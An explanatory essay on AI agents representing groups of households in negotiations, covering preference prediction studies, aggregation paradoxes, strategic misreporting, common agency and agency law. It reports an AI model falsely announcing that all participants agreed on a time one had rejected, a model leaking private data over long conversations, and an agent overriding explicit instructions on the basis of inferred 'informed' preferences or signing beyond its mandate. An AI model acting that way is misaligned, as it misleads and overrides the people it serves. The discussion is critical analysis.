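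Nobody has yet tested the idea on real shareholders. Fulay and colleagues suggest comparing the model's predictions with investors' actual votes on existing proposals. They warn that a model trained only on someone's votes about environmental and social issues might poorly predict their votes on other subjects.

Accurately predicting a household's choice does not give a model the authority to vote on the household's behalf. Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* distinguishes acting for someone from portraying someone as something, and a model that predicts a household's choice only portrays the household.

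The more ambitious part of the proposal is to predict investors' informed votes. Fulay and colleagues link this to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The idea is attractive because the household in the example is wrong about tariff C, and a representative that shares its mistake serves it badly.

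Relying on informed preferences is dangerous because it lets the agent justify overruling its principal. Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that anyone who claims to know what people's "real" selves want can ignore what they actually say, and even coerce them in their own name. If the representative votes for C against an explicit instruction and the family complains, the firm behind it can reply that the family still does not know enough, so no complaint would count as evidence that the prediction was wrong.

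More information doesn't lead everyone to one answer either. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) stress that the context of a decision shapes people's preferences. They discuss deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people study and debate an issue before giving their opinions, and point out that the resulting "considered judgment" belongs to a hypothetical public. A household might pick B after studying exit fees but C after reading about the climate. Revel and Pénigaud support using AI summaries of opinion to help people think, but warn against using them to make binding decisions.

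Fulay and colleagues also do not want AI proxies to impose a single "correct" preference. They suggest showing people the reasoned choices that a model attributes to them, for them to accept or reject. Informed preferences would then serve as advice. The representative would tell the family that C really does pay for a wind farm and ask whether they want to change their instruction. If they didn't answer before the vote, the instruction would stand. Some households would end up with a worse contract under this rule, but it keeps the decision with the people who pay the bill. The organisers could also check the model's predictions by thoroughly briefing a random sample of households and seeing what they choose.

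### Matching outcomes instead of answers

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) define a representative as faithful if the group gets the outcome that its principal's own participation would have produced, or one that is worth the same. They argue that counting how often a representative gives the answer its principal would have given is an incomplete measure of fidelity.

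Suppose a group could run the same negotiation many times, first with the people themselves and then with representatives in their place. Every run ends in some outcome *ω*, such as a contract, which has a value *Q*(*ω*) to each person. In a simplified form, the measure is:

gap = the largest value, over *τ* and *Q*, of | E[*Q*(*ω*)] with the people − E[*Q*(*ω*)] with the representatives |

Here E is the average over many runs, and *τ* is the procedure that turns what participants say into a decision. A gap of zero means perfect fidelity. Because the measure takes the largest value, a representative has to perform well under every procedure in the class and every way of valuing outcomes that the test allows.

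An exact copy of a person would always pass, but a representative doesn't have to be one. If the household would have written a long complaint about exit fees and its representative writes "no exit fees", the difference is harmless as long as the procedure treats the two messages alike. But a high rate of matching answers does not guarantee a good outcome, because early errors can spread through the later steps of a discussion. A representative might answer 19 of 20 questions correctly but wrongly say that its household accepts exit fees, and the other representatives would then respond to a position the household never held.

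The outcome test can miss unfaithful representatives in large groups. One wrong vote would not change the earlier result of 520 to 480, so a representative that voted wrongly, or at random, would still look perfectly faithful. The test would catch this if it used procedures in which a single vote can be decisive, or if it replaced all the members with their representatives at once.

Jarrett and colleagues tested their idea on data from an earlier experiment in which groups of three to five people in Britain looked for common ground on political questions, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person criticized the draft, and the mediator revised it. The data covered 1,662 discussions and 2,290 people. The researchers trained language models to write the criticism in a person's place, using that person's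 opinion and sometimes other information about them. They tested the models on people and questions that were not in the training data.

One participant had agreed that a wealth tax should be compulsory but worried that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The smaller trained model simply approved the draft. The larger one also agreed but repeated the worry about people leaving. The participant's comment made this easier because it referred back to an opinion they had already given.

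The researchers then fed the artificial criticisms to the mediator and compared the revised statements. Criticisms from models without the special training made the statements significantly less agreeable to the people concerned, while those from trained models reduced agreement little or not at all. When another AI model separately compared the statements, replacing one person made a modest difference whichever model wrote the criticism. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to ignore outliers. Replacing the whole group made a much larger difference, and the largest trained model then did clearly better than the others.

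This is encouraging but limited evidence. The models replaced only the criticism, so every discussion still began with people's own opinions. Another model estimated how much people would agree with each statement, without anyone asking the participants. The work dates from 2023 and used models that are small by current standards. Jarrett and colleagues intended their representatives for simulations and did not recommend them as substitutes for accountable human decision-makers.

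### Accuracy for individuals and for groups

How well a model predicts people's choices depends on the information it has about them. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports an early test using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on half the volunteers' choices and had them predict the other half's from short demographic descriptions. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

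The models generally did better than a rule that matched left-wing volunteers to Lula's proposals and conservatives to Bolsonaro's, so they picked up differences that party loyalty would miss. But all of them were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. If the buying group's representatives had the same bias, they would represent less educated households less accurately, and those households would have no way to tell.

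Interviews seem to help agents match their principals. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted their survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This is a useful baseline because people are not perfectly consistent, and no representative can be expected to match a person better than that person does. Fulay and colleagues expect interviews to make shareholder proxies more accurate and less biased, but note that investors would have to spend time teaching the proxies.

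A model that predicts individuals' votes accurately can still get the group's total badly wrong. Suppose a model predicts the votes of 100 men and gets 85 right. If eight of the 15 mistakes favour one party and seven favour the other, each party's total is off by one vote. If 13 favour one party and two favour the other, each total is off by 11.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) found this pattern in three American presidential elections. The study gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B the race, gender, age, education, ideology and political interest of 10,912 survey respondents, and asked the models how each person had voted. For the 2020 election, both models were about 85% accurate and came within about three percentage points of the overall Democratic share. But both overestimated the Democratic share among Native American voters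 by about 14 points. That group had only 89 respondents, so the size of the error is uncertain.

The errors for men and women were more consistent. In all three elections, both models made men look more Republican than they were. Claude's predictions implied a gap between men and women about three times as large as the real one. In effect, the models exaggerated real differences between groups. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI substitutes misportrayed identity groups and made their members look too much alike.

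Most of the obvious remedies did not work. Asking the same question five times barely helped, because Claude gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of voters. Telling Claude not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community raised its worst racial error in 2020 from 12 points to 26. Leaving out gender reduced the largest gender error by 42% for Claude and 22% for Llama, with no significant loss of accuracy. But leaving out race made matters worse, moving Claude's estimate for Black voters from nearly exact to 18.5 points too low. The results from Qi and colleagues therefore don't support a general rule of hiding demographic details from the model, and someone has to test the effect of removing each one.

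Accuracy can be a misleading measure of representation, because a model that barely distinguishes between people can still score relatively well. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared language models' predictions of survey answers with a baseline that ignores demographic information and predicts the centre of the answers. In 4,440 comparisons for particular subgroups, the models were more accurate than the baseline in only 157. Yet the baseline is useless for representation because it contains no information about how groups differ.

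These studies mostly measure how well a model predicts from a profile, but a household's representative should have much more information, including what the household has said about tariffs. The risk is greatest for households that have said little, because the model has to rely on labels such as "pensioner" or "electric-car owner". Before trusting the representatives with a vote, the organisers could ask 200 households to judge some old offers themselves and then compare each group's actual total with the predicted one.

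An agent shared by a group is harder to check than one that acts for a single person. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, notes that researchers can compare a model of one citizen with what that citizen says, while a model of a whole organization has to combine the views of members who disagree. One member's answers therefore can't show whether the agent represents the group faithfully.

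### How people feel about being represented

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran the largest of these experiments in which people actually had AI representatives. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, recruited Americans online, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation, and analysed the responses of 746. Every participant went through three processes in random order, each for dividing a budget among four priorities on a topic in AI policy. For privacy, the priorities included limiting government surveillance and paying people for the use of their data.

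In the process called Direct Discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing other people, while another AI drafted and revised the budget. In Pluralistic Agents, an AI representative briefly interviewed the participant and then debated in their place. In Single AI, one AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without any debate, using that interview and four artificial ones.

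Participants were most satisfied when they spoke for themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for Direct Discussion, 6.9 for Pluralistic Agents and 6.1 for Single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that having a representative closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between Single AI and Direct Discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Fairness ratings for Direct Discussion and Pluralistic Agents did not differ significantly.

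The 68% figure depends on the choice of measure. It matches the results of a separate satisfaction questionnaire, but representatives recovered 50% to 60% of the gap on the 10-point scale, and the published effect sizes imply about 40% on ratings participants gave during the processes. Participants preferred a representative to a single AI on every measure, so the ranking is more certain than the percentage.

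People generally agreed that their representatives had described their opinions accurately, but they still preferred to speak for themselves. Perceived accuracy explained little of this preference, since the gap in satisfaction was almost the same after the researchers controlled for it. Some comments suggest other reasons. One participant felt a loss of agency, and another thought the representative had been "steamrolled". People also changed their minds more when they took part themselves. Their preferred budgets moved by 15.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. This complicates the outcome test that Jarrett and colleagues propose, because to match the result of a person's own participation, a representative would have to predict how the debate would change that person's mind.

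Each participant met only AI discussants, even in Direct Discussion, so the experiment did not test a group of people. The budgets were also not binding. Asked to compare AI representatives with a discussion among humans, participants were evenly split, but none of them had tried the human version.

Satisfaction also does not show that an agent represented someone faithfully. People can like a process that gives them a poor result, particularly if they cannot see what they would have got otherwise. In a separate experiment by Anthis and colleagues, agents representing simulated people wrote rules for large groups of AI agents. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of the policies written by their own group, but also in 69% of those written by groups in which they had no representative. A household could likewise be happy with a contract that its representative did nothing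 to influence.

Researchers ran another 5,947 simulated budget debates to study what gives an agent influence. They randomly varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. An agent had more influence if its instructions told it to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state its principal's preferred numbers. Speaking later in a round also helped. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

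A follow-up with 6,000 debates estimated the size of these effects. The final budget was 6.2 percentage points closer to a simulated person's wishes when that person had an agent in the debate than when the budget came from another group. Every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points. If that rate holds across the range tested, moving from 5 words to 100 adds about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of having an agent in the debate. A household could therefore gain an advantage over its neighbours by telling its agent to be long-winded and stubborn. If all 1,000 households did so, the advantage would largely disappear and the debate would become much longer.

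The organisers of the buying group could limit the length of messages and rotate the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a speaking budget, though they have not tested it. The choice of model also matters. Among the five models in the main experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large had the least. Running every representative on the same model would remove that advantage, but it could also make the households' positions less distinct. This is a real concern because unsupervised agents on Habermolt, an experimental platform for debates between AI representatives, expressed similar opinions.

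## How one agent chooses when its principals disagree

Suppose a supplier offers the buying group two contracts (the figures are invented). One is a night tariff, which makes power cheap after midnight and expensive during the day. It would save each of the 400 households with an electric car $150 a year and cost each of the other 600 households $80. The other is a flat tariff, which would leave every bill unchanged. A shared agent can sign only one, and it cannot choose between them based on its duty of loyalty, because it owes the same loyalty to all 1,000 households.

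### A weighted sum with rules

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, treat this as a calculation. The agent looks for the action *a* that makes the following sum as large as possible:

*w*₁*U*₁(*a*; *C*₁, *p*₁) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*; *C*₂, *p*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*; *C*ₙ, *p*ₙ)

It may consider only actions in a permitted set, *F*(*S*, *Π*). The symbols have these meanings:

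- *U*ᵢ is the utility of principal *i*, or how good the action is for that principal.
- *C*ᵢ is the principal's private information, such as a household's electricity use or unpaid bills.
- *p*ᵢ is the principal's level of authority. A treasurer might rank above an ordinary member.
- *w*ᵢ is a weight of zero or more that sets how much the principal's utility counts.
- *S* is the information that principals have shared with the agent.
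- *Π* is the group's policy, and *F* contains the actions that the policy allows.

The policy contains two kinds of rule. Under a precedence rule, the agent may not grant a request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more authority. For example, if a general meeting of the buying group has banned exit fees, the agent must refuse a household's request to bring them back. Under an access rule, the agent may reveal one principal's private information only to principals whom the policy authorizes. The agent applies both kinds of rule before it adds up gains and losses, so no gain, however large, can justify breaking them.

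If every household has a weight of 1 and utility means dollars saved, the night tariff scores 400 × 150 − 600 × 80 = 12,000. The flat tariff scores zero, so the agent signs the night tariff and the 600 households without a car lose money. Raising only their weights to 1.3 lowers the night tariff's score to −2,400, and the agent signs the flat tariff instead.

Somebody has to choose the weights, because the formula does not supply them. Yang and colleagues describe them as "externally specified" and fix them in advance in their tests. A car owner could dispute even equal weights and argue for weights in proportion to electricity use, since heavy users bring the group more bargaining power. A pensioner could reply that $80 matters more to someone on a small income.

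Adding up the utilities is only one way to compare the options. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) mentions an egalitarian alternative based only on the outcome for the person who does worst. It would select the flat tariff, under which nobody loses anything.

Whoever sets the weights therefore decides between the car owners and everyone else before the agent has seen an offer. Setting them exercises authority over the members, so the members should approve the weights when they grant the mandate. If the organisers all own electric cars and choose the weights themselves, the group fails the test of adequate representation from *Amchem*.

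### When majority instructions contradict each other

Members are more likely to send the agent votes than utilities. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 households vote on an offer, in three blocs of 333, and all agree that the group should sign only if it accepts both the three-year price and the supplier.

| | Accept the three-year price? | Accept this supplier? | Sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | yes | yes | yes |
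| Bloc 2 | yes | no | no |
| Bloc 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, by 666 to 333 | yes, by 666 to 333 | no, by 666 to 333 |

Each bloc's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other, so the agent has instructions to accept both terms and to refuse the contract that contains them.

Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes an example from their work, in which a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Two of three judges find a valid contract and two find a breach, but only one finds both. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma. It can also arise when a group votes at different times. A political party might promise lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, then find in September that most members oppose cutting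 anything else. An agent that collects standing instructions over a year could end up with the same kind of conflict.

List and Pettit proved that a cleverer way of counting votes cannot solve the problem. They consider any rule that meets three conditions:

- It works for every combination of views that members could hold, as long as each member is consistent.
- It treats all members alike.
- It treats all propositions alike, so two propositions with the same supporters get the same result.

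No such rule can guarantee that the group answers every question, avoids contradictions and accepts whatever follows from its own answers.

The three blocs show why. "Accept the price", "accept the supplier" and "do not accept both" each have 666 supporters, so a rule that treats all members equally and all propositions equally must approve all three or none. If it approves all three, the group contradicts itself. If it approves none, it has rejected "do not accept both", so the group must accept both. But accepting both means accepting the price, which the rule has also rejected. This holds however many votes a proposition needs, so changing the threshold does not help.

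### What each remedy costs

The group could vote only on the two terms and let those votes determine whether to sign. The agent would then sign, and it could give the majority's reasons, but 666 households would get a contract they had voted against. This method can even require a decision that every member opposes. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two of them think the danger is serious, two think the device works and two think they can bear the loss of pay, so their votes on the conditions would require the purchase. But each worker rejects one of the three conditions, so all of them oppose it.

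Voting on the terms also rewards insincere votes. Bloc 2 objects only to the supplier, but it can stop the agent from signing by also voting against the price, which then loses by 666 to 333.

If the group votes only on signing, the agent refuses. This respects the majority on the question that affects people's bills, but the agent learns little from the vote about what to do next. Bloc 2 would accept the same price from another supplier, and Bloc 3 would accept a shorter contract with this one.

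A group can also rank the questions and let earlier answers settle later ones, for example by voting on the terms first. If the households instead vote on signing and then on the supplier, they refuse the contract but accept the supplier, so they must reject the price, although 666 of them like it. If they vote on signing and then on the price, they end up rejecting the supplier. The agent would look for a shorter contract in the first case and a new supplier in the second, so whoever sets the order of the votes partly controls the negotiation. List and Pettit warn that people often disagree about which questions should come first.

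Requiring a larger majority prevents contradictions if the threshold is high enough. With *k* propositions, each must have the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the voters. For the three questions here, that means more than two-thirds, or at least 667 households. Every majority in the table is one vote short, so the agent would have no answer to any question. The households would stay on their old tariffs, which suits those who wanted to refuse.

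Alternatively, the members could let one person resolve the contradiction, subject to appeal if enough of them object. List and Pettit observe that company directors have this kind of power, and that shareholders can revolt. A buying group could give the power to its AI agent, but the agent would then choose which majority to overrule. Under a more cautious mandate, the agent would have to report the contradiction and wait.

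Returning the question to the members works if discussion changes the pattern of their views. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, identifies a pattern that always makes majority answers consistent. The members can be lined up in a single order so that, for every question, all those who answer yes are on one side and all those who answer no are on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the middle member, whose own answers are consistent.

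The three blocs do not fit on such a line. The votes on price and supplier put Bloc 1 in the middle, but Bloc 1 is the only one that wants to sign, which would put it at an end. If Bloc 3 learned that the supplier handles complaints badly and rejected the supplier, the blocs would fit in the order 1, 2, 3. The majority would then accept the price, reject the supplier and refuse to sign. The blocs would still disagree, but the agent could follow the majority's votes by looking for another supplier.

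Discussion takes time, and List and Pettit leave open whether it brings people closer to agreement. Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, show how software could limit the delay when people have separate agents. Each agent announces its plan before acting. If two plans conflict, a human arbiter can decide, and if nobody decides in time, the system freezes the disputed part. The buying group could similarly keep negotiating billing terms while members reconsidered the price. But the supplier need not keep its offer open, and if the offer expires, freezing the price question has the same effect as refusing.

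The buying group's vote on signing should decide whether the agent signs, and its votes on price and supplier should only guide the agent's next round of bargaining. A court owes the parties reasons, which favours voting on each premise. But the households are spending their own money, so a contract that two-thirds of them oppose needs a better justification than that it follows from their other votes.

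### Why members may misreport what they want

A vote on whether to sign ignores how much each household would gain or lose. The agent could ask each household, but they would have an incentive to exaggerate.

An assistance game models an AI system that helps a person without knowing at first what that person wants, and learns by watching what they do. The system and the person share the same goal, so the person gains by teaching it honestly. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues extended the model to several people with different preferences. In their version, the system tries to do what is best for the group, but each person wants what is best for themselves and may gain by misleading the system.

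Suppose three households want 20%, 40% and 90% of the group's power to come from wind, and the agent aims for the average of their requests. If they are honest, it aims for 50%. The second household can get exactly what it wants by asking for 10%, because the average of 20, 10 and 90 is 40. In general, a household's best request is:

number of households × the share it wants − the sum of the others' requests

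If the answer is below 0% or above 100%, the household asks for the nearest possible figure. When all three do this, their requests settle at 0%, 20% and 100%. The average is 40%, and every household has told the agent a false preference.

A follow-up with the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), derives a more general version of this calculation for systems that learn from people's behaviour. A computer can quickly find the best misleading behaviour, so the difficulty of the calculation does not protect the group. A liar needs some idea of what the others will ask for, but a rough guess may be enough. For example, a household that expects the average to be too high gains by asking for less than it wants.

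The agent could use the median, the middle request, instead of the average. It would then aim for 40%, and no household could improve its own result by lying. This works because the households are choosing a single number and each is less happy the further the result is from its ideal. An electricity contract also has a price, a length and an exit fee, and a household's views on these may not fit this pattern.

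Without such a restriction, a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limits which rules can give each person a best strategy whatever the others do. If such a rule leaves nothing to chance, it must either allow only two possible outcomes or let one person choose. If it involves chance, it can only be a lottery among rules like these. A yes-or-no vote on one contract gives each voter a best strategy, but somebody has already chosen which contract to put to the vote.

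Fickinger and colleagues found a partial way out, which is to learn from choices that have real consequences for the people making them. A person in their model tries to maximize:

*β* × (the value to him of his own behaviour) + (the value to him of what the system then does)

*β* measures how much he cares about his own behaviour apart from its effect on the system. The larger *β* is, the more he loses by pretending.

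They calculated the effect for three people voting on three options, where the option with the most votes wins and chance breaks ties. A voter may gain by lying when the other two votes go to his second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, while voting for his second choice makes that option win. He gains from lying if he values his second choice more than the average of the three. This holds for one-third of possible preferences when he cares only about the group's result (*β* = 0). If he must also live with the option he votes for, and this matters to him as much as the group's result does (*β* = 1), the share falls to one-ninth.

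The agent could learn more from a household's electricity meter than from a questionnaire, because a household can easily claim that it would happily run its washing machine at midnight, but doing so for a month is a nuisance. The organisers should also limit each household to one submission. The follow-up by Fickinger and colleagues mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments by sending it huge numbers of extreme messages.

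Even honest choices don't show the agent how much each person would gain from an option. If the 1,000 households each chose a tariff for themselves, 600 would pick the flat one, although the night tariff saves the group more money in total. Fickinger and colleagues proved that a system that sees only which option each person prefers can keep choosing a worse option for the group, even if everyone is honest.

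### When principals pay the agent separately

Households might also try to influence the agent with money. Suppose the car owners offer the firm that runs it a $3,000 bonus for signing the night tariff, and the other households offer $4,000 for the flat one. The firm would earn $1,000 more by choosing the flat tariff. The car owners can reverse that advantage by adding $1,500 to their offer.

Economists call it common agency when several principals share one agent. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) gave the standard model, in which the principals all offer the agent reward schemes at the same time. The principals cannot see what the agent does, but they see the outcome and can make their payments depend on it. The agent cares only about the total it will receive.

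Each principal can in effect cancel the others' offers and replace them with a total of its own choosing, and none would leave in place a total that costs more than necessary. Bernheim and Whinston therefore found that whatever action the agent takes, the principals induce it at the lowest possible total cost.

The agent may still choose the wrong action. When principals pay it separately, it takes the best action only if they could have achieved the ideal result by cooperating, without paying extra because they can't watch the agent. If even a united group would have to pay extra, rivalry between the principals usually makes the outcome worse. "Best" here refers to total money. The model leaves the division of gains among the principals almost entirely open, and it doesn't assess whether that division is fair.

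Some of the assumptions fit an AI agent poorly:

- **Separate principals.** Bernheim and Whinston treat principals who act collectively as one, such as shareholders who disagree but have a procedure for setting managers' pay. A buying group that votes on one set of instructions is also a single principal in this sense. Common agency begins when blocs make their own offers.
- **An agent that responds to rewards.** Rewards, like penalties, work only on the firm that runs the software. The model would apply if the firm sold households a premium subscription that gave their requests priority.
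- **Hidden actions.** An AI agent can keep a record of every message it sends, which makes its conduct easier to check than a human broker's. The households benefit only if they get the record and somebody reads it.
- **Indifference to risk.** The principals in the model care only about their average payoff. A pensioner who would pay extra for a fixed price does not fit that description.

The usual models also assume that principals keep their promises and that the agent's message fully determines what each principal does. Han and Xiong (2023), in *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment*, show that the results can change when principals keep a final choice. In one example, two principals would each gain 1 by cooperating. But if the second has left its decision to the agent and the agent sides with the first, the first can gain 8 while the second loses 8. If the contracts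 are public and the second keeps its final choice, it can anticipate this and protect itself, so cooperation becomes possible. When both the contracts and the agent's messages are secret, keeping a final choice makes no new outcome possible.

If the blocs in the buying group give separate instructions, they should publish them and let each bloc confirm its own after seeing the others. Separate payments are harder to defend because they let the richer bloc buy more weight, regardless of the weights the members approved. A supplier's commission would let an outsider buy weight too. The group should pay the firm a single fee and forbid it to accept any other payment.

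### How well current models follow the rules

Once a group has settled its weights and rules, the agent has to apply them. Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models on Muses-Bench, a set of three tasks in which one AI assistant serves several simulated people. Because most chat systems are built for a single user, the researchers had to put everyone's messages into one user's turn and label each with a name.

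The benchmark tests whether a model obeys given rules. It does not test whether a model can combine people's preferences fairly, because the researchers fixed the priorities in advance. They do not recommend their fixed ranking of authority for real use. They think that in practice authority should come from sources such as ownership, delegation or consent, and that users should be able to contest a decision.

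GLM-5.3, whose weights are publicly available, had the highest average across the benchmark's five scores, at 90.5 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average among proprietary models, at 87.0.

In the first task, people with different levels of authority gave the assistant instructions, some of which conflicted. For example, a chief executive might tell the assistant to stop a project while an engineer asked it to continue. Nearly all the models followed instructions less accurately when the instructions conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 to 86.8, GLM-5.3's from 94.2 to 91.2, and the older Claude Haiku 4.5's from 86 to 62.

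Yang and colleagues also gave four models scenarios in which the most junior job title usually had the highest authority. Three handled these scenarios, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it partly relied on job titles instead of the stated rule. An agent for the buying group might similarly defer to a member who calls himself the chairman. Giving the four models a register of everyone's authority and a procedure for resolving conflicts clearly improved one model's performance but worsened another's.

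The second task was to share confidential information with some people and keep it from others. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for usefulness, so it failed to give about four in ten authorized people what they asked for. Claude Sonnet 5 was more useful, at 84.1, but scored 91.1 for privacy, having started at 99.7 in the first round and declined over ten rounds. GLM-5.3 did well on both, with 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for usefulness, so the trade-off is not fixed. Because privacy can decline as a conversation goes on, a short test could make an agent look safer than it would be in a long negotiation, where it might have to protect members' data and the highest price the group would pay.

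Arranging a meeting was the hardest task. The assistant had to find a time that suited every required attendee, and in half the cases it had to ask about constraints that people had not mentioned. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded only 80.1% of the time. Llama-3-70B, an older model, announced that everyone had agreed on a time that one participant had just said was impossible.

Success fell substantially as the number of participants rose from two to 20, and the conversations became longer. The benchmark includes no group near 1,000 participants. Using a weaker AI model to play the participants also lowered success rates by 3 to 28 percentage points.

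Much of the difficulty seems to come from keeping track of separate people. Yang and colleagues repeated the meeting task with four models, but had one organizer answer for everyone, using the same calendars. The success rate rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. The buying group would probably get better results if it settled disagreements by vote and gave the agent one set of instructions than if the agent had to reconcile messages from 1,000 households during the negotiation.

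## What the agent may and may not do under a grant

The households can give the agent only powers that they have themselves, however they settle their disagreements. The Roman jurist Ulpian stated this rule for property when he wrote that nobody can transfer more rights than he has. A tenant who "sells" the landlord's house normally gives the buyer nothing, however generous the contract is.

### Powers that no majority can grant

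Locke used the same rule in the *Second Treatise* to limit governments. He wrote that "nobody can transfer to another more power than he has in himself". No individual has arbitrary power over another person's life or property, so a legislature, which has only the power individuals gave it, cannot have that power either. If each of 700 people lacks a power over the other 300, all 700 together lack it too.

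Suppose 700 of the 1,000 households vote to let the agent sell everyone's electricity readings to an advertiser. The agent may then sell only those 700 households' readings. The same majority cannot authorize it to charge $50 to each household that voted no. Even a unanimous vote could not authorize the agent to bribe a supplier's employee, because no household may do that itself.

One objection is that groups often have powers that no member has alone. A club can expel someone, and a cooperative can charge a fee to members who voted against it. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that an association's legitimate powers are only the sum of those its members transfer to it. On this view, the club can expel a member because she accepted its rules when she joined. Nozick's critics reply that fair institutions can have authority that nobody transferred to them, which would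 explain taxation more easily. A private buying group does not need to settle that dispute, because all its authority comes from its members or a statute. But it does need to read its own rules carefully, because a rule that lets a general meeting "take steps to lower members' bills" does not obviously cover selling their data.

### Acts reserved to the person

People also have some powers they cannot hand over. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, lets others make many decisions for an adult who lacks capacity, but it does not let them consent to marriage or sex, or vote in public elections, on the adult's behalf. In most American states, an agent with a power of attorney cannot write the principal's will. A witness cannot have someone else swear an oath in their place.

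The law bars people from delegating some acts, for different reasons. A will or an oath is supposed to show what the person thinks, while a public vote would be easier to buy if people could freely transfer it. Legislators can make exceptions, as Britain does by letting a voter who will be away appoint a proxy. Lavi's proposal for AI agents that vote on legislation would therefore need a change in the law, whereas shareholders already routinely appoint proxies.

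Some acts are also morally reserved for the principal. If a household wrongly accuses a neighbour of stealing electricity and its agent sends an apology that nobody in the household has seen, the neighbour has not really received an apology.

Signing an electricity contract is not a reserved act, so the households can delegate it. They should still make decisions about the mandate themselves, because an agent that could extend its own expiry date or raise its own price limit would not be bound by either.

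### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

Actual authority is what the households have permitted. The words of the mandate give express authority. The agent also has implied authority to do whatever the job reasonably requires, such as asking a supplier to explain a fee. It cannot infer permission for a three-year contract from a mandate that allows two years, however good the price.

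Apparent authority has to come from the principal's conduct, so the agent's own assurance is not enough. If the households introduce the agent as their buyer and mention no limits, a supplier may assume that it has a buyer's usual powers. This rule protects the 980 households that never answered the organisers' letter, because they have done nothing from which a supplier could infer consent, and the organisers cannot create the appearance of consent for them.

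Households can also approve an unauthorized act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Under the American Law Institute's rules, ratification generally has the same effect as permission given in advance. The household must know the important facts and accept the whole deal. It can no longer ratify the deal once the supplier has withdrawn.

### One unauthorized signature

Suppose the mandate allows contracts of at most two years, but the agent signs one for three years at 24 cents per kilowatt-hour. In this invented example, the group has 1,000 households that each use 4,000 kilowatt-hours a year, and a comparable contract would cost 22 cents per kilowatt-hour in the third year. The extra year costs the group 2 cents × 4,000,000 kilowatt-hours, or $80,000, which is $80 per household.

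| What the supplier relied on | Does the contract bind the households? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| The households introduced the agent as their buyer and mentioned no limits | Yes, through apparent authority | The households, who can claim $80,000 from the firm that runs the agent |
| The agent's own assurance that it could sign for three years | No, unless they ratify it | The supplier, which may have a claim against the firm for wrongly implying that it had authority |
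| A copy of the mandate, which stated the two-year limit | No, unless they ratify it | The supplier, which knew the limit |

If the households run the software themselves, there is no firm to bring these claims against. They may have nobody to sue except the software's developer, whose terms may exclude such losses.

If the contract does not bind the households, they can reject or ratify it. They cannot keep the price and drop the third year unless the supplier agrees. If they are coprincipals, each can ratify only for itself, so a supplier that priced the deal for 1,000 customers might get 600. If they belong to a cooperative, the body that could have authorized a three-year contract can ratify this one.

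A household might also ratify by its conduct, for example by accepting the new rate without complaint after learning about the third year. An automatic payment from a household that has not read the contract is much weaker evidence of ratification, because the household does not know what it would be approving.

### Passing the job to another agent

By default, an agent may not pass its authority to another agent. The principal chose this agent and might not trust another. Locke applied the rule to legislatures, arguing that people had given them power to make laws, not to make other legislators. Permission to sub-delegate can be express or follow from custom or the nature of the job.

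In the English case *De Bussche v. Alt* (1878), a shipowner told his agents in China to sell a ship for at least $90,000. With the owner's approval, they passed the job to Alt, a dealer in Japan. Alt bought the ship himself for $90,000 and resold it for $160,000. The court made Alt hand over the profit, because he owed duties directly to the owner even though the agents had appointed him.

AI agents can pass work to other agents within seconds, so the buying group should state in the mandate which tasks its agent may pass on. Collecting prices is a good candidate, but signing is not.

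### A mandate that software can check

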